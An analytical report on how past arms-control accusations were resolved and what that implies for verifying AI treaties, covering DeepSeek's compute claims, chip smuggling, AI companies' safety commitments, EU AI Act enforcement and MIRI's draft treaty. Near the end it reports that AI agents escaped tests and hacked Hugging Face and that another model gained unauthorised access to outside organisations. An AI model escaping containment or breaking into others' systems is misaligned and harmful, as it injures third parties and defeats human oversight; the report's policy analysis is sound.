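The suspicion about highly enriched uranium on Iran's centrifuges faded after more than two years, mainly because Pakistan supplied parts for comparison. Other arms control accusations have also rested on evidence that turned out to mean something else. Some came from faulty measurements or misread intelligence, others from disputed science, and a few from governments that probably knew the charge was false. The cause of an accusation limits what can settle it. For example, a better formula can resolve an accusation based on a measurement error, but not one that the accuser knows is false.

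### Soviet tests that looked too large

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States had no instruments at the Soviet test sites, so its analysts estimated each explosion's size from seismic waves recorded outside the Soviet Union. In January 1984, President Ronald Reagan reported to Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the limit.

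The estimates depended on a formula that converts the magnitude of the waves (m) into the explosion's yield in kilotons (Y). Published versions for the American site in Nevada and the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, are roughly

Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Semipalatinsk: m = 4.48 + 0.79 log Y

The rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the energy of seismic waves, while the colder rock under Kazakhstan lets more of it through. An explosion of 150 kilotons therefore has a magnitude of about 5.7 in Nevada and 6.2 at Semipalatinsk. An analyst who put 6.2 into the Nevada formula would estimate the yield at about 650 kilotons. American agencies knew about the difference and corrected for part of it. But the magnitude scale is logarithmic, so if their correction was too small by 0.1, a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of 200.

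Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, attributed "incorrect claims of Soviet cheating" to this failure to allow properly for geology. By then, other seismologists had recalculated the yields using surface waves, which the deep rock affects much less. The seven largest Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982 all came out close to 150 kilotons, as one would expect if the Soviet government was testing up to the limit but not beyond it. In 1986 the CIA changed its method and cut its estimates by about a fifth.

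The argument continued after the numbers improved, partly because people disagreed about how much proof they needed. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, pointed out that this depended on each person's view of Soviet motives and of what counted as significant cheating.

The treaty provided for an exchange of data that could have tested the accusation, but the dispute held up the exchange. Each side had agreed to disclose the yields and geology of a few past tests so that the other could correct its formula. They would do so only on ratification, however, and the treaty was stuck in the Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*.

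In August and September 1988 the two governments avoided this problem with a joint experiment. Each set off a nuclear explosion at its own site while the other's scientists measured it with a cable in a nearby hole. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and scientists can calculate the yield from the wave's speed without assuming anything about the rock deep below. In 1989 Soviet scientists published data on 96 earlier explosions at Semipalatinsk (cited in Ringdal 1989). A new verification protocol took effect in December 1990. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020) found that a formula made for the Soviet site closely fits the yields Russia announced in the early 1990s.

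### An earthquake under the Kara Sea

On 16 August 1997, seismic stations recorded a small tremor in the Russian Arctic. CIA analysts first told senior officials that it was a nuclear explosion, according to RFE/RL, and American officials asked Russia whether it had broken its pledge not to test. Russia denied doing so and demanded an apology. The Washington Times reported the suspicion 12 days after the event.

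The analysts had some reason for concern. Russia was carrying out weapons-related experiments at its test site on the island of Novaya Zemlya that week. According to the Arms Control Association's *Testing the CTB Regime*, Russia said that these were permitted subcritical tests, which produce no self-sustaining chain reaction, and that the United States was doing the same in Nevada. *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty* (1997), a commentary in *Nature*, explained that by bad luck, the nearest station that usually helps to tell small explosions from earthquakes supplied no data that day.

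But NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, quickly established that the tremor had come from under the Kara Sea, at least 100 km from the test site (Ringdal et al., 1997). A small aftershock followed at the same spot within hours, which is typical of earthquakes. *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event* compared the waves with those of past explosions and, using data from two other stations, found the same location. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), experts in the United States, Britain, Norway and Canada soon agreed that the tremor was a small earthquake.

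Admitting the mistake took longer than finding it. In October the Washington Post's *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* reported that the administration had still not cleared Russia, and that some officials and scientists partly blamed the reluctance of the CIA and senior policymakers to admit a blunder. CIA director George Tenet eventually appointed a panel of outside experts. On 4 November the CIA announced the panel's conclusion that the event was not nuclear, though the seismic data could not show for certain whether it was an explosion or an earthquake. This cleared Russia of a nuclear test, but the Arms Control Association complained that the panel's refusal to call the event an earthquake made the monitoring network look weaker than it was.

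### Tubes, trucks and forged letters

The American case against Iraq in 2002 and 2003 drew on several separate mistakes. In 2001 Iraq had tried to buy some 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA believed they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Centrifuge experts at the US Department of Energy thought they were better suited to artillery rockets, since Iraq already made a rocket with the same 81-millimetre diameter. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with them. The main intelligence assessment of October 2002 recorded the disagreement, but officials who argued publicly for war seldom mentioned it.

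IAEA inspectors went to the rocket factory, examined Iraqi purchasing records and interviewed staff. On 7 March 2003, Director General Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of any use for the tubes other than rockets. Iraq's repeated requests to suppliers for tighter tolerances had seemed suspicious, but according to the records, Iraq made them because committees kept revising the rocket's design after failed tests.

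At the same meeting, ElBaradei rejected papers that supposedly showed Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The State Department had publicly named Niger in December, and President George W. Bush had referred to uranium from Africa in a speech in January. The United States had held copies of the papers since October but gave them to the Agency only on 4 February. The Agency's experts soon found errors that anyone could have checked, such as a letter dated October 2000 that carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. In July the White House conceded that the claim should not have been in the president's speech.

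A third claim came from an Iraqi engineer in Germany whom intelligence officers called Curveball. He described truck-mounted laboratories that made biological weapons, and Secretary of State Colin Powell presented his story to the Security Council on 5 February. German intelligence had questioned him and sent summaries to the American agencies, which relied on his account without ever interviewing him. Powell cited three other sources, but one was a defector whom American military intelligence had already labelled a fabricator in a notice that the speech's drafters had missed.

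Three days after the speech, UN inspectors visited the warehouse where Curveball had said the trucks came and went. They found a wall where the trucks would have had to drive through, and their samples tested negative. In March Hans Blix reported that UNMOVIC had found no evidence of mobile biological laboratories, and the war began two weeks later. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004, and in 2011 he admitted that he had made the story up.

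Before the war began, inspectors had answered the claims about the tubes and the Niger papers and had begun to undermine the claim about the trucks. This made little difference in Washington, partly because the burden of proof was on Iraq, and partly because officials who were sure Iraq had a hidden arsenal took each inspection that found nothing as a sign that the weapons were well hidden. Iraq was not formally cleared until June 2007, when the Security Council ended the inspectors' mandate.

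### An empty tunnel in North Korea

In August 1998 the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence had found thousands of workers digging a huge underground complex at Kumchang-ri, North Korea. Officials suspected a secret reactor or plutonium plant, either of which would have broken a 1994 agreement that froze North Korea's plutonium programme. North Korea denied the charge and at first demanded $300 million to let Americans inspect the site. In March 1999 it agreed to visits. The United States promised more food aid but denied that this was payment for access.

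An American team spent several days there in May 1999, measuring and photographing the tunnels, which were unfinished and almost empty. In June the State Department announced that the site contained no reactor or plutonium plant, finished or under construction, and that its layout was not suited to either. A second visit a year later found nothing new.

The visit was convincing even though North Korea had months to remove equipment, because a reactor needs a large hall, cooling and ventilation, and removing equipment doesn't change a tunnel's shape. The same delay would have made a clean result almost worthless if the question had been about a few centrifuges. Similarly, an AI inspector's visit could show that a bare building never had enough power and cooling for 10,000 chips, but not that it never held 100.

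The result did not clear North Korea as a whole. It was buying enrichment technology from Pakistan in the same period, and in 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a working centrifuge plant at a different site.

### Yellow rain

In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins from fungi as weapons in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft spraying a yellow substance, followed by bleeding, vomiting and death. A University of Minnesota laboratory reported finding the toxins, called trichothecenes, in samples from the region, including a leaf and twig from Cambodia.

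The yellow spots contained a great deal of pollen. Supporters of the accusation suggested that weapon makers had added it to make the toxin easier to inhale. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and several colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, that the spots were bee droppings. The pollen grains were hollow, as they are after a bee has digested them. In 1984 the group travelled to Thailand and watched swarms of wild honeybees shower the ground with yellow droppings. British and American military laboratories tested many more samples without confirming the toxins. An American government team began re-interviewing refugees in late 1983 and found many of their accounts inconsistent or second-hand.

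This evidence counts strongly against the claim that the yellow spots were a toxin weapon. It counts less strongly against the refugees' reports of attacks, since some of them may have seen smoke, tear gas or another chemical and connected it with spots they noticed later. A few researchers still think the American charge was partly right, and the US government has never withdrawn it.

The main failure was a lack of controls. Nobody had first collected leaves from villages with no reported attack to see whether they also had yellow spots, or sent laboratories enough blank samples to measure how often they reported toxins that were not there. A secretariat can guard against the same mistake by testing an AI monitor on data centres known to be compliant.

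### Accusations in bad faith

In February 1952, during the Korean War, North Korea and China accused the United States of dropping insects infected with plague and other diseases. The United States denied the charge and asked for an investigation by the International Committee of the Red Cross. North Korea and China refused, and in July the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for one. China instead hosted a commission of sympathetic foreign scientists under the British biochemist Joseph Needham. They upheld the charge, relying largely on evidence and witnesses that their hosts supplied. Captured American airmen also signed confessions, which they took back after their release.

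In January 1998 a Japanese newspaper published extracts from Soviet documents about the charge that the United States had used biological weapons in the Korean War. The documents described the charge as false and explained how officials had prepared fake infection sites before foreign visitors came. According to one of them, the Soviet leadership told Mao Zedong in May 1953 that it had been misled. The documents are handwritten copies, and outside researchers have not seen the originals, so a few historians still defend the accusation. But a memoir by Wu Zhili, a senior Chinese army doctor in the war, gives a similar account and calls the affair a false alarm. The charge may well have begun with frightened soldiers who found insects on snow, and become a deception only after officials saw that the evidence was poor and decided to fabricate more.

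Russia's 2022 complaint about biological laboratories in Ukraine is harder to classify, because the Security Council refused to investigate and nobody outside the two camps has ruled on it. Russia based its case on real documents, which showed that the Pentagon had paid for work on dangerous pathogens in Ukraine, that some projects studied birds and bats that cross borders, and that laboratories had destroyed samples after the invasion. Russia also cited an American patent for a drone that could release infected mosquitoes.

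The United States and Ukraine replied that the money came from a programme, in place since 2005, to secure Soviet-era pathogen collections and detect outbreaks. The Pentagon said it had provided about $200 million over two decades to support 46 laboratories and other health facilities. A public health laboratory also has good reason to destroy its samples when an army is approaching. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine and had no mandate to investigate one.

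Almost everything in the Russian file would look the same if the laboratories did ordinary disease research, so the file was weak evidence of a breach. Russia published the charge within two weeks of invading Ukraine, and it proposed a commission of diplomats on which it would have had a seat. These are some signs of bad faith, but they do not prove that Russian officials disbelieved their own claim.

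### Denials that were false

Governments have also denied breaches that happened. In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began to die of anthrax. In March 1980 the United States suggested that a military laboratory had released the bacteria, which would mean the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and in 1988 it sent doctors to the United States to present evidence for this. Meselson, who had correctly identified "yellow rain" as bee feces, found their account plausible.

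President Boris Yeltsin admitted in May 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson then led a team to the city, and its results, published in 1994, left little doubt that this was true. At least 66 people had died. Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip about 4 km long that began at the military compound, and livestock had died further along the same line. The strip matched the wind direction on 2 April. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples hidden from the KGB, and these showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria rather than eaten them.

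The Soviet Union also spent six years denying that its radar near Krasnoyarsk broke the treaty on missile defence. In September 1987 it let three members of the US Congress walk through the half-built station. The visit helped them understand what the radar could do, but the breach was already visible from space, because the treaty allowed radars of this type only on a country's borders, facing outwards. When Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted the violation, he complained that it had taken the leadership four years to get to the truth.

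The Soviet Union's sincere denials about its nuclear tests sounded like its insincere ones about Sverdlovsk and Krasnoyarsk, so a council should give a denial almost no weight either way. How a state responds to an offer to check is more informative. In the Korean germ warfare case, the accusers kept neutral investigators out. But this behavior can also mislead, as when North Korea negotiated for months over access to a tunnel that was empty.

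### The tremor near Lop Nur

The American charge that China secretly tested a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020 could still prove true, like the one about Sverdlovsk, or false, like the one about the Kara Sea. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, made the charge on 6 February 2026 and accused China of hiding its tests by decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. The Arms Control Association reported that China's foreign ministry called the charge "completely groundless". China also complained that the charge was a pretext for new American tests, which had some basis, since President Trump had announced plans to resume testing three months earlier.

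The CTBTO first said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the day China allegedly conducted one, according to KRDO. It later confirmed two tiny events and gave coordinates almost 60 km apart, although nobody can locate signals that weak with much precision. NORSAR independently found a small signal from the region. Its head of seismology and verification, Ben Dando, told NPR that the mix of waves was consistent with an explosion, but that only one station had recorded it and a natural event remained possible (NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*).

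The American theory is physically possible. Decoupling in hard rock like that at Lop Nur might reduce the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 20 to 40, so a 200-tonne test would look like one of 5 to 10 tonnes. The Semipalatinsk formula, extrapolated far below the explosions it was made for, gives about 6 tonnes for the reported magnitude of 2.75. But small earthquakes and mining blasts can reach the same magnitude. Because the theory includes deliberate hiding, it also fits weak evidence almost as well as strong evidence, so the match does little to confirm it.

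Further analysis has not settled the question. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, reanalysed the day's recordings and began from three possibilities: a test too small for the network to detect, a signal the analysts overlooked, or no event at all. According to CSIS, satellite images of the site neither support nor disprove the charge. The United States may hold secret evidence.

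The Wall Street Journal reported in September that American officials had held quiet talks with China amid doubts about its compliance, according to Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). They asked China to answer the accusation during multilateral meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca (Williams, *Trump-Xi Jinping, the nuclear dossier emerges*, 2026). On 6 October CNN reported that officials had also discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites, an idea China had raised first (CNA, *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites*, 2026). The talks were informal and covered both test sites and laboratories, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (2026). On 9 October China's foreign ministry said the reports did not match the facts (Phoenix Television, 2026).

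A visit to Lop Nur might still help, because a nuclear test would leave a cavity and radioactive material underground for decades. Inspectors would need to know where to drill, though. *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the United States set off an underground chemical explosion on 30 September to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests. The results may help more with future suspicions than with a faint recording from 2020.

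### What has settled accusations, and how fast

The table counts from the first public accusation to the point at which good evidence or an admission largely settled it.

| Accusation | True? | What settled it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tests above 150 kilotons | No | Joint measurements at the test sites | 4 years 8 months |
| Test at Novaya Zemlya | No | Seismic data and an outside panel | 10 weeks |
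| Nuclear plant at Kumchang-ri | No | A voluntary visit | 10 months |
| Centrifuge tubes in Iraq | No | Inspections and purchasing records | 6 months |
| Uranium from Niger | No | A check of the documents | Under 3 months |
| Biological weapons trucks in Iraq | No | The CIA's review of its source | 15 months |
| Germ warfare in Korea | Almost certainly not | Copies of Soviet documents | 46 years |
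| Sverdlovsk anthrax | Yes | An admission, then fieldwork | 12 years |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Yes | An admission | 6 years |

Shared data settled false accusations fastest. Foreign seismologists could check the American claim about Novaya Zemlya because they had their own recordings, and the Niger papers were discredited soon after someone outside the accusing government was allowed to read them. Visits helped when they addressed a narrow question about something hard to move. The slowest cases ended only after a change of government or policy, because the state that held the evidence did not want to share it.

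Formal clearance has been much rarer than good evidence of innocence. The State Department cleared Kumchang-ri promptly and by name, but it had asked for the visit and could present it as a success. In most other cases, the officials who would have had to withdraw the charge had made it themselves or worked for those who had. The United States still has not withdrawn its yellow rain accusation, decades after the Soviet Union dissolved. An accused state has good reason to care, because a charge that was never withdrawn can make other governments more likely to believe the next one.

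An AI treaty could make its secretariat responsible for closing cases. If a government reported a suspected training run, the secretariat would have to state by a fixed date whether the evidence supported the suspicion, contradicted it or left the question open, and publish its conclusion as widely as the accusation. Without the "open" option, staff would feel pressure to clear a state because time had run out. The treaty should also let the council reopen closed cases and correct its own findings when new evidence appears. For example, if the council had found a laboratory noncompliant because of a wrong efficiency estimate, it could redo the calculation and withdraw the finding without deciding that anyone had acted in bad faith.

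### Penalties for abusive requests

The OPCW's Council can block an abusive request for an inspection and charge the accuser some of the cost, but it can do little else. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the council could make the accuser pay for the secretariat's preparations and suspend its rights to request inspections and to sit on the council.

These penalties remain untested, and they would not have applied to any of the accusations described here. Governments made those accusations in speeches, reports to legislatures, leaks to newspapers and debates at the UN, where false charges carry no formal penalty. A treaty that harshly punished mistaken inspection requests might encourage governments to accuse each other in public instead, although an inspection is far more likely to reveal the truth.

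A council should judge an accuser on what it knew when it requested an inspection and how honestly it presented that, not on whether the inspection found a breach. A government that honestly considers a breach 60 per cent likely will be wrong four times in ten, and if it were penalised each time, it would stop asking for inspections. By this test, the suspicion about Kumchang-ri was reasonable, even though the tunnel turned out to be empty. The Niger papers would have been a better case for a penalty, had they been part of an inspection request, because the accuser had held them for four months without making checks that would have exposed them as forgeries. An AI treaty could give the council evidence for this judgement by requiring accusers to disclose their doubts and dissenting analysts' views to the secretariat in confidence.

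## What have disputes over AI commitments shown so far?

No AI treaty is in force yet, so no government has accused another of breaking one. The closest cases are disputes over how much computing companies used, where their chips went, and whether they kept their safety promises. In some, outsiders could not fully establish the facts, while in others both sides accepted the facts but disagreed about what a rule or promise meant.

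### DeepSeek's chips and chip-hours

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model that came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek said that training had taken 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, this came to $5.576 million. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Newspapers treated the $5.6 million as the full cost of catching up with Silicon Valley, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day.

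DeepSeek had not made that claim. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explained that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. Much of the public dispute was therefore about what "training cost" means.

The chip-hours themselves were a question of fact, and outsiders could partly check them. V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which anyone can confirm because DeepSeek published the model. DeepSeek gave the training data as 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula then gives

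6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Averaged over the 2.664 million chip-hours of the main training stage, this is about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, or 17 per cent of the H800's peak for 8-bit operations. Epoch AI called this efficiency unspectacular and was more puzzled that the run had been so expensive. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used a different method and predicted a similar total of about 2.5 million chip-hours.

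A check like this can expose a big lie but not a smaller one. If DeepSeek had claimed only 500,000 hours, its chips would have had to run at more than 90 per cent of their peak, which nobody manages in training. But DeepSeek did not publish its training data, so outsiders cannot check the number of tokens. Training on twice as many tokens in the hours it reported would imply an efficiency of about 35 per cent, which is also believable.

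Outsiders knew far less about how many chips DeepSeek had. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and server spending of $1.6 billion. They qualified the chip count with "we believe". Their estimate does not contradict DeepSeek's account, because a company can own 50,000 chips and train one model on 2,048 of them. DeepSeek also shared its chips with the hedge fund that created it, High-Flyer, which used some of them for trading.

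The H100s mattered most politically because the United States had banned their sale to China in 2022. In June 2025 a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of them. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully purchased H800s. Neither side published an inventory, and the dispute remains unresolved.

Patel and colleagues had suspected that DeepSeek withheld the amount of computing used for R1 because it would show that the company had more chips than it admitted. In September 2025 DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that turning V3 into R1 had taken about 147,000 H800-hours, roughly 5 per cent of V3's total, though these numbers, too, come only from the company. DeepSeek also acknowledged owning older A100 chips, which it had used for preparatory work.

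Suppose a treaty had capped training at 10²⁵ FLOP. If the cap covered only the final run, V3 would have used a third of it, and no plausible error in DeepSeek's figures would change the verdict. If the cap also covered experiments, the verdict would depend on how much compute they used, which DeepSeek left out of its figures and nobody outside the company knows. At the same efficiency, another 5.4 million chip-hours would have broken the cap, and 20,000 chips could run that many in 11 days. Analysts spent weeks checking the figure for the final run, but it would not have settled whether V3 broke this broader cap.

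OpenAI separately accused DeepSeek of training on the output of OpenAI's models. Testing this would require OpenAI's records of requests and DeepSeek's training data, but neither company has given outsiders access to its data.

### Smuggled chips

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. That December the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Workers had relabelled the chips with the name of a nonexistent company.

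On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled into China. It was the first time he had acknowledged this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). His admission is good evidence of smuggling because he had strong reasons to deny it, but he was stating a general belief and did not establish how many chips had been smuggled or who had sent them. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. That range is too wide to be acceptable in any register of chips.

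Senators focused on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia was still investigating Megaspeed and had found no proof that it smuggled chips. But Megaspeed had blocked some efforts to inspect shipments, so the lack of proof is only weak evidence that it did not smuggle them. Nvidia is also a poor judge of the matter because it profited from the sales. In addition, its CEO, Jensen Huang, had an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, which senators raised at the hearing (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

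Whether Nvidia itself did anything wrong is a separate question. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang maintained the company had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. AP reports that the Justice Department is also investigating. Nvidia's defence is that it did not know. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia. The letters would show what the government had told the company, so they could settle what it knew about Megaspeed even if no one finds a smuggled chip.

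### Late reports and ambiguous promises

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. In 2023 it had promised the White House to publish reports for all significant new public releases, and in Seoul in May 2024 it had signed commitments that included public transparency about risks. Google published a short safety document that critics found thin on 16 April, and a fuller report in June. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments.

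Nobody disputed these dates. Google answered that the March version was an "experimental" release and that the report was due when the model became generally available, which happened on 17 June. The April document was three weeks late on the critics' reading but two months early on Google's. The critics had the better argument, because the public could already use the model in March, and the risks of a release do not depend on its label. But the Seoul text sets no deadline for a report. Google later said that it was meeting its commitments and that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model. No official body ruled on the charge, because none was responsible for doing so.

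California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turned some promises of this kind into law. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The state's Attorney General enforces the law, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. Its framework required special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project saw no sign of them. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", but said it had clarified in the model's safety report that the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work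 independently for long periods (Fortune, 2026).

How the rule is read determines which facts matter. If the Midas Project is right, the high rating is nearly enough to settle the case. If OpenAI is right, someone has to measure the model's autonomy, and there is no agreed test for that. OpenAI wrote the rule and interpreted it in a document released with the model at issue. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law, but no official finding has become public.

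In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a more serious incident, in which its AI agents had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. The incident fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### How the EU decides

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a working procedure for finding that a developer has broken its obligations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, both investigates and decides, mostly through its AI Office. Companies can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts.

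The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue in the notification that a specific characteristic makes the model an exception. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model is still classed as a systemic risk and the developer's extra duties remain. The presumption is therefore rebuttable, but the burden of proof is on the developer, which has the records.

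The Commission can also classify a model that falls below the threshold, as V3 does by DeepSeek's figures, based on other factors such as the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the number of users. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can prompt it to do so by issuing an alert. An alert needs a simple majority and must give reasons and facts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. An alert can also lead the Commission to demand documents or evaluate the model.

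The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) has governed evaluations and formal proceedings since 10 August. The Commission may require access to a model's weights, its source code and the machines that run it. It can also make a company switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators are doing, presumably so that the company cannot learn what the tests are. A company has at least 21 days to respond in writing to preliminary findings against it.

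The company may then also see the documents behind the findings, with other parties' secrets blacked out. Outside lawyers and technical experts whom it names can normally read the full file, provided they do not share the contents with the company. Iran had asked for similar access over the alleged studies. The Commission can still withhold a document in exceptional cases. It can reopen a closed case if it relied on incomplete or misleading information.

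An AI treaty could copy most of these steps but would have difficulty matching the Commission's leverage. A company has to answer the Commission's questions if it wants to sell in Europe, whereas a large state can refuse to answer an international secretariat without facing a comparable consequence.

### What the Commission has done since August

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. The requests went to more than 30 companies, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*.

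The first real test came from the summer's escapes. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, a model from Anthropic gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). By November the Commission was asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

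The companies had disclosed the escapes themselves, so the main argument is again about wording. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers think the exemption covers models that are still being tested. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could nevertheless count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The second reading seems closer to the law's purpose, since a model that breaks into another company's computers harms someone outside the lab. But neither the Commission nor a court has adopted it.

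As of 6 December, the European Commission had made no finding. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal proceedings could begin that month or be delayed until January.

The Commission has modest capacity to check the replies. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups and several researchers complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them, including claims about compute. Until it does, a developer could stay below the threshold by understating its training compute by half, and the Commission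 might be no better able to notice this than the analysts who checked DeepSeek's figures.

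## How would proposed AI agreements decide on a breach?

The European Commission can decide a case because a law in force sets out how. Researchers have drafted agreements that would bind states instead of companies. Most of these drafts define what is forbidden more precisely than the process for finding a state in breach. National laws have a similar gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 127 records of AI prohibitions, and 56 per cent did not mention who would detect a breach.

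### The MIRI draft

The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, published in November 2025. MIRI expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all cognitive tasks, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Its draft would therefore halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) describes the same limits and procedure.

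The draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek's V3 used more than three times that much. A developer that wants to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must report the run in advance, hand over the code, give supervised access to the data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring.

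A technical secretariat, the Coalition Technical Body, would coordinate the monitoring. The Executive Council above it would at first have only two members, the United States and China. The council would act by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. Any party could request a challenge inspection, but both council members would have to approve it. The host would then have 24 hours to open the site, compared with 108 under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and during that time officials could search people and vehicles leaving it. The host and the accuser would both have to accept the inspectors, and no country would have to admit more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

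Under the draft, a party with a complaint sends it to the accused state, the council and the head of the technical body. The accused has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the accuser can take it to the council, which determines whether there was a violation. The draft sets no deadline or standard of proof for the council's decision, and a council member accused of a breach can vote on its own case. Its one presumption is that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, which settles the motive but not whether the training took place.

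MIRI describes the council as a possible "neutral arbitrator". It would have no neutral member if either the United States or China accused the other, though it might be neutral if the two were judging a complaint against another country, such as Brazil.

A party may also act before any finding if it has "credible evidence" that someone is working towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement. These "Protective Actions" include cyber sabotage and military strikes on data centres. The acting state must explain itself publicly and, except in urgent cases, must first try other measures, such as sanctions. The council reviews the action afterwards, but it needs consensus, so a council member that attacked could block any criticism. MIRI accepts in its commentary that no agreement can stop a state from defending itself, and hopes that a procedure measured in hours and days will be fast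 enough for states to wait for a ruling.

### Rival designs

The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a closely related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The draft sets almost the same limits, but its council works very differently.

| | MIRI's draft | *Tentative Draft* |
|---|---|---|
| Council | The United States and China at first | The UN Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected states |
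| Needed to order an inspection | Both members | A majority |
| Needed to find a breach | Both members | A majority |
| Access to information on declared training | The United States and China receive all of it | The agency keeps it unless it determines that the training violates the treaty |
| Deadline for a finding | None | None |
| Standard of proof | None | None |

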